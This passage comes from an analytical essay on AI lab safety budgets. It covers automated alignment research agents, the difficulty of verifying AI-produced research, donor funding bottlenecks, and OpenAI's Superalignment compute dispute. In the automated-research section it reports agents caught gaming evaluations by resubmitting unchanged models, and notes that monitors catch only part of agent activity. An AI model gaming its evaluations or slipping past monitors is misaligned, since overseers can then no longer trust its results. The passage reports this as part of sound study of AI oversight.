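That result makes the agents look better than they should, because they could see a low score and try again, while the people each submitted an idea and couldn't revise it. The scoring made this a bigger handicap, since an idea that improved four benchmarks but missed the fifth scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen those results might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

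The agents also had more chances to score well by luck, because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If every method were equally good and scores differed only by random noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the test as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier labs, with more time and better incentives, might have had stronger ideas.

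Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), makes more modest claims. Its title omits "Reliably", and its abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot".

The agents' price matters more to the defence of low budgets than their win does. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the chips they trained on, while one human idea cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues write that researchers' time still limits progress on such failures, because people have to propose a method, run it and check the result. If agents can do most of that, a lab can make up for part of the talent shortage with compute, which it already has in enormous quantities.

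At $4 an hour, an agent working around the clock costs about $35,000 a year. A budget of $100 million would pay for more than 2,800 of them for a year, again before the cost of their experiments. The field had about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025.

Those agents wouldn't be worth 2,800 researchers, partly because they tend to do the same thing. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposed methods used the same basic approach, taken from a well-known paper. When the team made two extra agents propose only methods that another AI judged sufficiently novel, the results in the open-ended test were much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. More compute can therefore add some variety, but returns to adding agents would still diminish.

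In one experiment relevant to the shortage of senior researchers, the team gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents needed no help finding answers, but people had already chosen the important questions by deciding which ten failures to fix and how to measure them. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict David Africa's view that choosing the right question is now the scarce skill.

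The researchers also ran an experiment closer to a lab's real problem, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet raised the model's score on an alignment test covering the ten failures to 65%. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. The test measured only the failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, so it can't show that the model Sonnet trained was nearly as well aligned overall as the released one.

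### What smarter AI would leave unsolved

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* challenges the idea that this kind of progress will keep pace with the danger. It argues that the main barriers to alignment research are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity, which a more intelligent model doesn't supply. The paper rejects what it calls the "big" claim, that a lack of AI capability is what limits alignment research. If that claim were true, every more dangerous model would also be a better alignment researcher and would supply much of the solution to the problem it poses.

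Even a brilliant automated researcher can't give itself a share of the company's chips, make a product team adopt its method or delay a release when its results are bad. People have to create procedures for these decisions, and persuade others to follow them, before the results arrive.

The August study gives the ICML paper some support. The agents worked quickly because people had built them an environment with secure test data, rules, monitors and an independent evaluator. The team read about 25 test questions and 25 model answers for each benchmark before including it, which comes to at least 2,000 items for ten failures with four to six safety benchmarks each. The agents also needed an existing benchmark for each failure, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures in frontier models may not have one.

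However, a small team built all this, and the code is public. Building this kind of institutional capacity takes money and time, but not exceptional talent. If the ICML paper is right, leaders who spend little because they expect AI to do the research soon are making a mistake, since the lab should be paying now for the organisation that will direct the AI and act on its findings.

### Checking the results

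The most serious obstacle to turning compute into alignment research may be checking the results. Human research in this field is already hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), gives several reasons to expect that research done by AI will be even harder to judge. The argument applies even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

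The concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what an experiment on today's model implies about a more powerful one. If people train an AI to produce research they approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they don't notice. Some may also be mistakes that no person would make. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being studied that it is being tested for hidden goals.

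Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Copies of the same AI are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand more studies from them may add much less confidence than a lab thinks.

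Like Yudkowsky, Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error to correct such mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, makes a similar point about training AIs to do research. Capability research has plenty of tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe and reward, but alignment research may have too few.

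In a report on cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. The August study used the same general approach, in which people or AI systems try to provoke bad behaviour before release. Monitors also caught 39 cases of cheating by the study's agents in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the study's reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers say that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

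Some alignment research is easier to check than this. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that much of it resembles biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. A lab also doesn't have to check everything. At two hours each, checking all 1,601 methods would take one person most of two years, but checking only the best method for each of the ten failures would take 20 hours.

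### A new limit and an old budget

Human attention is already scarce in labs that use many agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation, and an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions are waiting for a person about 80% of the time. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. These figures cover all kinds of work, so they don't measure how well people check alignment research, but they suggest that any shortage there would be of human attention.

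If checking takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly, the researcher can produce at most five times as much. The supply of researchers would then limit output again, and a defender of low budgets could say that talent is still short.

But each person who can check the work would also be worth up to five times as much, so a worried leader should want more checkers and be willing to pay more for each. The lab could train some from its existing staff, because judging whether an experiment was sound takes less originality than inventing it. It could also pay independent teams to repeat important results by different methods, which would help catch errors caused by shared assumptions. This spending would increase the safety budget even though agents are cheap.

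Perhaps money can't buy good enough checking, because no available person can tell a sound alignment result from a convincing mistake. Extra spending on automated research might then achieve little, or even make a lab falsely confident. A leader could give that as the reason for a low research budget, but couldn't consistently also count on AI to solve alignment later, because that plan would only work if somebody could recognise the solution when the AI produced it.

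## Donor money that goes unspent

Labs keep their safety budgets private, but charitable donors publish far more about theirs, and some have more money for AI safety than they manage to give away. If donors whose only aim is to prevent a catastrophe can't find good uses for their money, a lab leader might reasonably claim the same difficulty.

### Coefficient Giving's vacancies

The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. On 13 May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a senior member of its AI staff, advertised jobs there in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name lukeprog. He expected about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to go to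 AI grants in 2026, plus more from dozens of other donors. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. When a job stays unfilled, he wrote, those millions usually "just sit in an account for another year".

Grantmakers judge applications and renew earlier grants, but the slowest part of their job is creating new organisations. A grantmaker identifies a gap, finds someone to lead a project that would fill it and helps that person get started. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for this work, although Muehlhauser would have liked to do both. Coefficient also routinely hires fewer people in its hiring rounds than it planned.

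Higher pay might relieve some of the shortage. If an extra $1 million a year attracted one more good grantmaker, the cost would be about 3% of the $30 million that person directed.

Coefficient's growth suggests that hiring more grantmakers helps a funder spend more. Its technical AI safety team roughly tripled in 2025, and the team's grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. By its own account, the value of its grants per dollar stayed about the same. That counts against the claim that returns on outside research had already diminished, though the grantmakers were judging their own choices, and the value of research often takes years to become clear.

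### Five organisations and $50 million

The blogger Scott Alexander asked in the comments how money could go unspent when good organisations still wanted more of it. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient's standards. Palisade, Apollo and METR study what AI systems can do and how they might misbehave, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. Alexander said he hadn't thought the list through and meant it only to show that such groups exist.

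Alexander also described the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, to look into applicants for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund does more harm than good and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied the next day with four reasons why a good group might still be short of money. They point to different shortages.

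| Why a good group may lack money | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| It wants to rely less on Coefficient, and other donors' money is harder to get | Money from other donors |
| It could do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires | Uses that meet Coefficient's standard |
| It has only recently found a use for more money, and Coefficient funded it not long ago | Grantmakers' time |
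| It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion | Grantmakers' time |

Only the reason about value per dollar resembles the labs' defence. But a project that falls below Coefficient's standard may still be well worth its cost, because the standard depends on what else Coefficient could do with the money. A lab that turned down the same project would probably use the money to build or sell stronger models.

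Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five groups, mostly within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, so it's unclear whether each could have used $10 million more. The five gifts would have totaled $50 million, or 5% of what Coefficient expected to give to AI that year. That wouldn't have solved Coefficient's problem, but it is more than Muehlhauser's lower estimate of what a new grantmaker would move in their first year.

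One commenter asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. Suppose $100 million a year is available for grants. A careful grantmaker can move only $30 million of it but prevents $3 of expected loss with each dollar, while a quicker one moves all of it and prevents $2 with each. After subtracting the grants, the careful grantmaker's net benefit is $60 million and the quicker one's is $100 million. The quicker one does more good here because the careful one leaves $70 million unspent. With enough careful grantmakers to spend the full $100 million, the net benefit would be $200 million.

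Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, answered that, as far as he could tell, grantmakers across the field already investigated less thoroughly than they had a year earlier. Muehlhauser's defence was that the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses among the applications it receives, while Coefficient's new staff would spend most of their time on planning and on creating projects. Nobody can do that in a month of part-time work. But this difference doesn't explain why Coefficient couldn't also hire temporary reviewers to clear its queue of renewals.

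Some groups would stay short of money even if Coefficient had all the staff it wanted. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. A group that lobbies for AI regulation can therefore run out of money while research charities have plenty.

### Too few grantmakers or too few founders

Few people investigate AI safety grants, but the field is also small. A rough estimate from March 2026 put the number of grantmakers at 30 to 60 worldwide. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, assumed 50 grantmakers and about 1,400 people working on AI safety, or 28 for each grantmaker. If the average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker would have about three organisations to look after, and many of the 1,400 work for labs or governments and don't need grants.

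A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and thought it more useful to compare grantmakers with the people who *could* work on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded. He said that if money is plentiful and good projects are rare, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

Aaron Scher made a similar objection in July. When a funder has plenty of money and many strong applicants, it can set a fairly low bar and spend quickly. He thought Coefficient had plenty of money but few obviously strong applicants. In that case, extra grantmakers help only if they can get good projects started, and he had seen no evidence of how often they succeed. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" with this approach, including some large new organisations, but gives no success rate.

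Muehlhauser had already partly conceded Scher's point. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), he wrote that no significant project was pursuing most of the activities that would help, mainly because funders received no promising applications. In the May post he called the shortage of founders another bottleneck, but argued that grantmakers with more time could find more founders.

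So Coefficient seems to be short of both grantmakers and founders, but neither shortage means that the field lacks researchers or ideas. Muehlhauser says dozens of projects need starting, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialist auditors, and technology for checking whether parties to an agreement are keeping it. Yudkowsky complains of almost the opposite, that nobody knows what would help. Muehlhauser's examples come mostly from policy and oversight, so money left unspent because nobody is available to run those projects doesn't show that alignment research has run out of good uses for money.

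Coefficient extended its May hiring deadline because too few people had applied, but more than 1,500 eventually did, according to an email from Coefficient that a rejected applicant later posted. When a commenter asked why it didn't hire the runner-up after a strong candidate turned down an offer, Muehlhauser answered that runners-up often fell below its bar and that managers' time was also scarce. Managers' time limits how many beginners Coefficient can hire, much as mentors' time does in research.

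Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and a poor grantmaker can do harm. One commenter cited Coefficient's own early grant to OpenAI as a decision that looks terrible in hindsight. But if every unfilled post leaves $30 million unspent, Coefficient has good reason to take more chances on people. It could, for example, give applicants it narrowly rejected a small budget and promote those who use it well, much as another commenter, Peter Slattery, suggested.

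### The shortage of 2023

Money hasn't always been plentiful. In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth reported that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked good people and projects, but that within a month or two money had become scarce instead. Lightspeed Grants, a small funder, had received far more promising applications than it could afford, and he had heard that the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for his own work, was also short of money. Wentworth wasn't a grantmaker and relied mainly on casual conversations, so his report is weaker evidence than Coefficient's account of its own vacancies. He also didn't know whether the shortage would last.

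FTX had collapsed the previous November, and its charitable fund had collapsed with it. The fund had encouraged people to leave their jobs for AI safety, and many of them stayed in the field after the funding ended. Wentworth also thought that alignment had become mainstream, and that researchers might be entering the field faster than donors.

Since then, funding has grown faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022 and expected to give about $1 billion to AI in 2026. The newer figure is nearly 14 times as large, though it may cover a wider range of work. The number of technical staff, growing by about a fifth a year, would only have doubled over the same period. Coefficient also moved towards projects that take more of its employees' time, just as it had much more money to distribute.

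The 2023 funding shortage matters to the labs' defence because Amodei was already talking about a 10% or 20% risk that year. A few million dollars would have paid for work that experienced grantmakers considered promising. Lightspeed aimed to distribute about $5 million in its first round, a little over 1% of Anthropic's compute bill for the year.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Donors may soon have far more money than Coefficient does. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways some of that wealth could reach charity. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is another source of money.

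| Source | Value on paper | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion at the $83 offer price | Pledged 80% of their shares, can withdraw the pledge, and can't sell most shares for up to a year |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Holds 5% of the company and has no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic's employees and the company's matching gifts | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
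| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Has begun making large commitments |

These sums come to more than $400 billion, but they are almost entirely shares. The OpenAI Foundation's total is $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Anthropic's shares moved by more than $30 in their first three days of trading. Even after employees can sell, they may put the proceeds into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

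The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets. It took its current form only in October of that year, when OpenAI restructured, so the low figure may not mean that money was sitting idle. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report, puts its more recent commitments at $1 billion in eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid.

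How much will go to preventing a catastrophe is even less certain. The OpenAI Foundation's three initial priorities include curing diseases and "AI Resilience", which covers practical technical work on AI's benefits and risks. *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (La Nación, 2026) reports that the foundation set aside $250 million in May to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and that neither it nor Anthropic had published detailed plans for its full endowment by late October. Anthropic's founders haven't chosen recipients either. Some of their money could go to global health or animal welfare, and charities in those fields are also courting Anthropic's newly rich employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

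Some safety groups would refuse the money. METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives because it wants to be impartial and to appear impartial (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). An auditor with this policy could be short of funds even when people at the companies it audits have billions to give.

In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours expects limited grantmaking capacity to delay much of the new money for years. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and wants more applicants, so the two organisations' warnings aren't independent. So far, most of the money on this list is unspent for reasons unrelated to the field's capacity. For example, some founders aren't allowed to sell their shares until late 2027.

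### A $20 billion backlog

In July 2026, before Anthropic's share sale, PierreChuzeville, in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026), modelled how much of this wealth the field could use. The model takes the donors' assets and removes what they can't yet sell, what they won't pay out that year and what they will give to other causes. The remainder is the money available for AI safety in a strict sense. The field then spends all of it or as much as it can handle, whichever is less:

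`usable spending = min(money available, capacity)`

In the base case, the money available rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.41 billion in 2027, then jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level, and stays there. Usable spending in 2028 is $0.92 billion, 4.2 times the 2025 level, which leaves $5.92 billion unspent that year. From 2028 to 2032, donors have about $34 billion available and the field uses about $14 billion, leaving a backlog of $20 billion. Capacity catches up in 2033, and by 2035 the field could spend $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what donors offer.

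The jump in 2028 comes entirely from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, who both start selling shares that year in the model. The model assumes that each year the founders give strict AI safety about 4.7% of a $78 billion pool and the foundation gives it about 1.4% of a $222 billion pool. At the same rates, the newer values of $112 billion for the founders and $167 billion for the foundation would produce about $7.7 billion a year, only modestly more than the older values. Nobody outside these institutions knows whether the rates are realistic. If the founders gave nothing to AI safety, more than half of the money and most of the backlog would disappear.

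The capacity limit is even harder to check. The post describes it as "talent-adjusted" and puts the details in a spreadsheet, but the published results imply that capacity grows by an average of about 49% a year between 2028 and 2035. The backlog depends heavily on that rate and on the starting capacity. The alternatives in this table keep the model's $6.84 billion a year.

| Capacity in 2028 | Growth each year | Unspent by the end of 2032 | First year with no surplus |
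|---|---|---|---|
| $0.92 billion | 20% | $27 billion | About 2040 |
| $0.92 billion | About 49% on average (the model) | $20 billion | 2033 |
| $0.92 billion | 100% | $14 billion | 2031 |
| $2 billion | 49% | $11 billion | 2032 |

Growth of 20% a year would match the recent growth in technical safety staff. Coefficient's technical team increased its grants by over 250% in a year, from $40 million to over $140 million. But it started from a small base, and a single team can grow by hiring experienced people from elsewhere in the field, which the field as a whole can't do.

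The model's starting point looks too low. Coefficient alone expected to direct about $1 billion to AI in 2026, which is more than the model's $0.92 billion ceiling on what the field could use well from all donors combined in 2028. The model defines AI safety more narrowly, which could explain some of the difference. But the ceiling would be plausible only if a fair part of Coefficient's money went to work outside that definition, or if Coefficient was already spending more than the field could use well.

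The model's ceiling is also sharper than any real one, because a field that exceeds its absorptive capacity still gets something, though less, for each extra dollar. A donor who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe might be willing to fund projects well below Coefficient's standard. Donors can also raise the ceiling by paying to train grantmakers and founders, and the post mentions redirecting some of the surplus towards building capacity. PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast. It shows that donations could grow much faster than a field's ability to use them, but its $20 billion figure depends mostly on untested assumptions about capacity.

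### A lab funding its own teams

A frontier lab can fund its own safety researchers without any of these intermediaries. Its managers already know the researchers and can follow a project from week to week, so the lab doesn't need an outside grantmaker to find them. Work can begin without a founder setting up a charity or a donor waiting for permission to sell shares, and the researchers don't turn down their employer's money to protect their independence.

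A lab that wanted to fund outside researchers would face more of the donors' problems. It would need people to choose the recipients, and METR would refuse its money.

Part of Coefficient's difficulty also applies to a lab's internal budget. A lab needs people to choose which projects to support, and a new team needs a leader, just as a new charity needs a founder. A lab that tried to multiply its safety staff by 31 in three years would run out of people for both roles, but the critics' case doesn't depend on growth that fast.

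Labs can also spend on compute, which absorbs money much faster than new charities can. Anthropic's safety compute may cost roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion a year. That is close to the total Coefficient expected to give to AI from Good Ventures in 2026, and to the model's limit for the whole charitable field in 2028. One company can use that much because an experiment that needs ten times as many chips doesn't need ten times as many founders. The larger experiment may not produce ten times as much knowledge, but we can't judge that from a donor's vacancies.

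When a safety team asks its own lab for more compute, the lab has already dealt with most of the problems that hold up donor funding. It has hired the researchers, seen their earlier work and given them a manager, so a shortage of grantmakers can't explain a refusal.

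## Safety teams that were refused compute

A shortage of talent or ideas can't easily explain why a lab refuses compute to its own safety researchers, because they already work there, have an experiment in mind, and want chips that the company controls. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted about ten months.

### What OpenAI pledged

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and run it on "vast amounts of compute".

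In the same announcement, OpenAI played down all three shortages that defenders of low budgets cite. It wrote that many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, that researchers could study many of the problems on existing models, and that machine-learning experts with no background in alignment could make enormous contributions. OpenAI was recruiting, so it had reasons to sound hopeful. But having written this in July 2023, it can't easily claim that it lacked ideas or researchers over the following year.

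Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (April 2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, reports that Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 argued for an in-house team instead. Leike told the reporters that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

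### Ten months of requests

OpenAI reviews its compute budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers can ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for a new project. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that its budget never came close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely rejected its flex requests (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 21 May 2024). Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions.

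In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

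Leike resigned in May 2024. In posts on 17 May he said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" (CNN, 2024) and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

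These accounts are consistent, but they may not be independent, because Fortune and the New Yorker could have spoken to some of the same people. Most of the sources were also close to the team, not to the executives who had to weigh its requests against everyone else's. Leike did put his name to his complaint, at a time when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause.

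### Did the promise belong to the team?

On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI also said in its reply that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company, not one team. Altman repeated this in a 1 August post, reproduced by LatestLY, that referred to "safety efforts across the entire company".

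The 2023 announcement partly supports him. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet", but it also expected "many teams to contribute", and it promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to a department. Other teams' research on that problem could therefore count towards the 20%. Ordinary product safety couldn't, unless OpenAI changed the promise, because OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional.

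According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati about the compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her reported response is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account, because if other teams had been using the promised compute, she could have told him so.

### What 20% meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The source mentioned several possible methods, which would give the team very different amounts of compute in the first year.

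| Reading of the pledge | First year, as a share of the compute secured by July 2023 | Total over four years, in years of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 0.8 |
| 5% every year | 5% | 0.2 |
| Very little for three years, then most of it in the fourth | 1–2% | 0.2 |

Under the last reading, giving the team 1–2% in its first year would not have broken OpenAI's promise, because the company had until July 2027 to provide the rest. But it disbanded the team before providing it.

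The word "secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The New Yorker's sources were estimating a share of the company's compute while the team existed, and that compute had probably grown since the announcement. If it had doubled, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, close to the 5% reading.

The promise also takes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. If that compute tripled every year, then even on the strictest reading, a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023 would be 6.7% of its compute by July 2024, 2.2% by July 2025 and 0.7% by July 2026. Altman's 2024 post left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily think he was promising 20% of all OpenAI's compute, an amount that would increase as the company grew.

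### The sums involved

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Of that, 1–2% is $50–100 million, and 20% is $1 billion. OpenAI spent about $500 million of the total on the final training runs of the models it released, so 20% for alignment would have cost twice as much.

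The next table shows these sums divided among 25 people, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. That price is within the range Denain and Wu use for two Chinese labs.

| Share of research compute | Cost in a year | Cost per team member | Chips per team member, running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $2 million | About 110 |
| 2% | $100 million | $4 million | About 230 |
| 20% | $1 billion | $40 million | About 2,300 |

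These figures only indicate the scale. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of its research spending in 2024. The 1–2% was a share of all the company's compute, including what it used to serve customers. The team also existed for less than five months of 2024. The New Yorker values the pledge at potentially more than $1 billion, which is at least of the same order of magnitude.

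The table partly supports OpenAI's defenders. A hundred chips each is a lot by most researchers' standards, and it's reasonable to doubt that 25 people could have made good use of 2,300 each. But even if the team could use only 5% of the company's compute well, an allocation of 1–2% gave it less than half of that.

### What a refusal can prove

A safety team that has researchers and experiments ready but can't get chips is limited by compute. This is direct evidence against the claim that a shortage of people or ideas was holding the team back. It doesn't show whether the refused compute would have reduced the risk of catastrophe by much.

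Researchers don't usually pay for the chips they use, so they have reason to keep asking for more until another chip would be nearly useless to them. Managers would therefore have to refuse some requests even from a team with far too much compute. Nobody can directly observe whether the research reduces risk enough to justify its cost, because the reduction needed is too small to measure. Raising the team's share from 2% to 20% in the illustration costs $900 million. At the $1 trillion loss used earlier, the research would have to cut the odds of catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points to pay for itself.

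Better indirect evidence would include:

- usage records showing that the team kept its existing chips busy
- the rejected proposals themselves, with their costs and the decisions that each result could have changed
- small experiments whose results kept improving as researchers added compute
- ratings of rejected safety proposals and approved capability proposals by people who belonged to neither team
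- a similar experiment at another lab that led it to train or release a model differently

Outsiders have little evidence about this. Anthropic, a rival lab, evidently thought the direction worth pursuing, since its automated researchers later worked on the same problem as the team's December 2023 paper, training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. But Anthropic's larger study of automated alignment research ran mostly on small models, which suggests that some good experiments need far less than a fifth of a lab's chips.

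Formal models can't show whether safety compute reduces risk, because they have to assume that it does. If it does, Gan's simulations are relevant to how OpenAI should have spread its 20% over time. Among the rules he tested that give safety a constant share, a lab loses little by committing to one before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities. When safety work takes compute away from serving customers, his baseline lab uses relatively more safety compute early on, which is the opposite of saving most of the 20% for the fourth year.

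OpenAI's leaders may simply have thought that this research had a low return. In reply to Leike's posts, Altman and company president Greg Brockman emphasised rigorous testing and tight feedback. Kahn took this to mean much more work on models under development and less on theories about making future ones safe. According to Tech Brew, Altman later admitted to the magazine's reporters that his "vibes" were a poor fit with much of traditional AI safety. Someone with that view could be sincerely worried about AI and still refuse the team's requests. But his reason would be a low opinion of the research rather than a shortage of people to do it, and less than a year earlier his company had called the same research critical to its mission.

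The decline in access to compute after November 2023 also makes it doubtful that managers were judging the requests purely on their scientific value, since Sutskever's vote against Altman didn't make anyone's experiments worse. The decline isn't proof of politics, though, because Sutskever was one of the field's leading scientists and his absence may have weakened the experiments. If the source who said the shortage existed from the beginning is right, politics explains less, but then it looks as though OpenAI never seriously tried to provide the compute.

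The refusals may also have driven away some of OpenAI's supposedly scarce talent. Besides Leike and Sutskever, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers from various teams who left within a few months. They had different reasons. One, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. But Leike named compute among his complaints, and an employer that considers such people almost irreplaceable should be willing to spend a lot on chips to keep them.

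### When every team is short of chips

The team may have been treated no worse than any other. Chips were extremely hard to buy in 2023. That May, Elon Musk said they were "considerably harder to get than drugs", a remark quoted in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. OpenAI also had to serve a fast-growing number of customers, and its capability researchers surely had requests refused too. Kahn's sources give no refusal rate for other teams, so outsiders can't check whether safety researchers fared worse.

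A general shortage still doesn't explain the size of the cut. If the Superalignment team had asked for the full 20%, and OpenAI's teams together had asked for twice as much compute as the company had, cutting every request by the same proportion would have left the team with 10%. For proportional cuts to leave it with 1–2%, the teams would have had to ask for 10 to 20 times as much compute as existed. The team may have asked for much less than 20%, but then OpenAI was turning down even smaller requests.

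When chips are scarce, giving one to a safety team means taking it from a product or a capability experiment, so each decision shows which use the managers valued more at that moment. If chips were plentiful, a lab could give its safety team everything it wanted without giving up anything else, and outsiders would learn very little about its priorities. Scarcity is therefore a reason to pay more attention to how a lab divides its compute. It does mean that the lab gives up more to do safety work, which premise 1 allows a leader to consider.

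A lab's supply of compute isn't entirely fixed, either. Epoch AI published an estimate that OpenAI was using around 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. The best-funded frontier labs together probably used less than half. Other companies were using much of the rest and wouldn't have given it up cheaply, and a lab in 2023 might have waited months for new chips. But over a four-year pledge, how many chips a company can get depends mostly on what it is willing to pay.

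### Compute at other labs in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent figures come from Anthropic. Besides the 6% of research compute that went to safety in July 2026, it reported a safety share of about 12% for the research that AI itself carried out, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted compute as capability compute when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also warns that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

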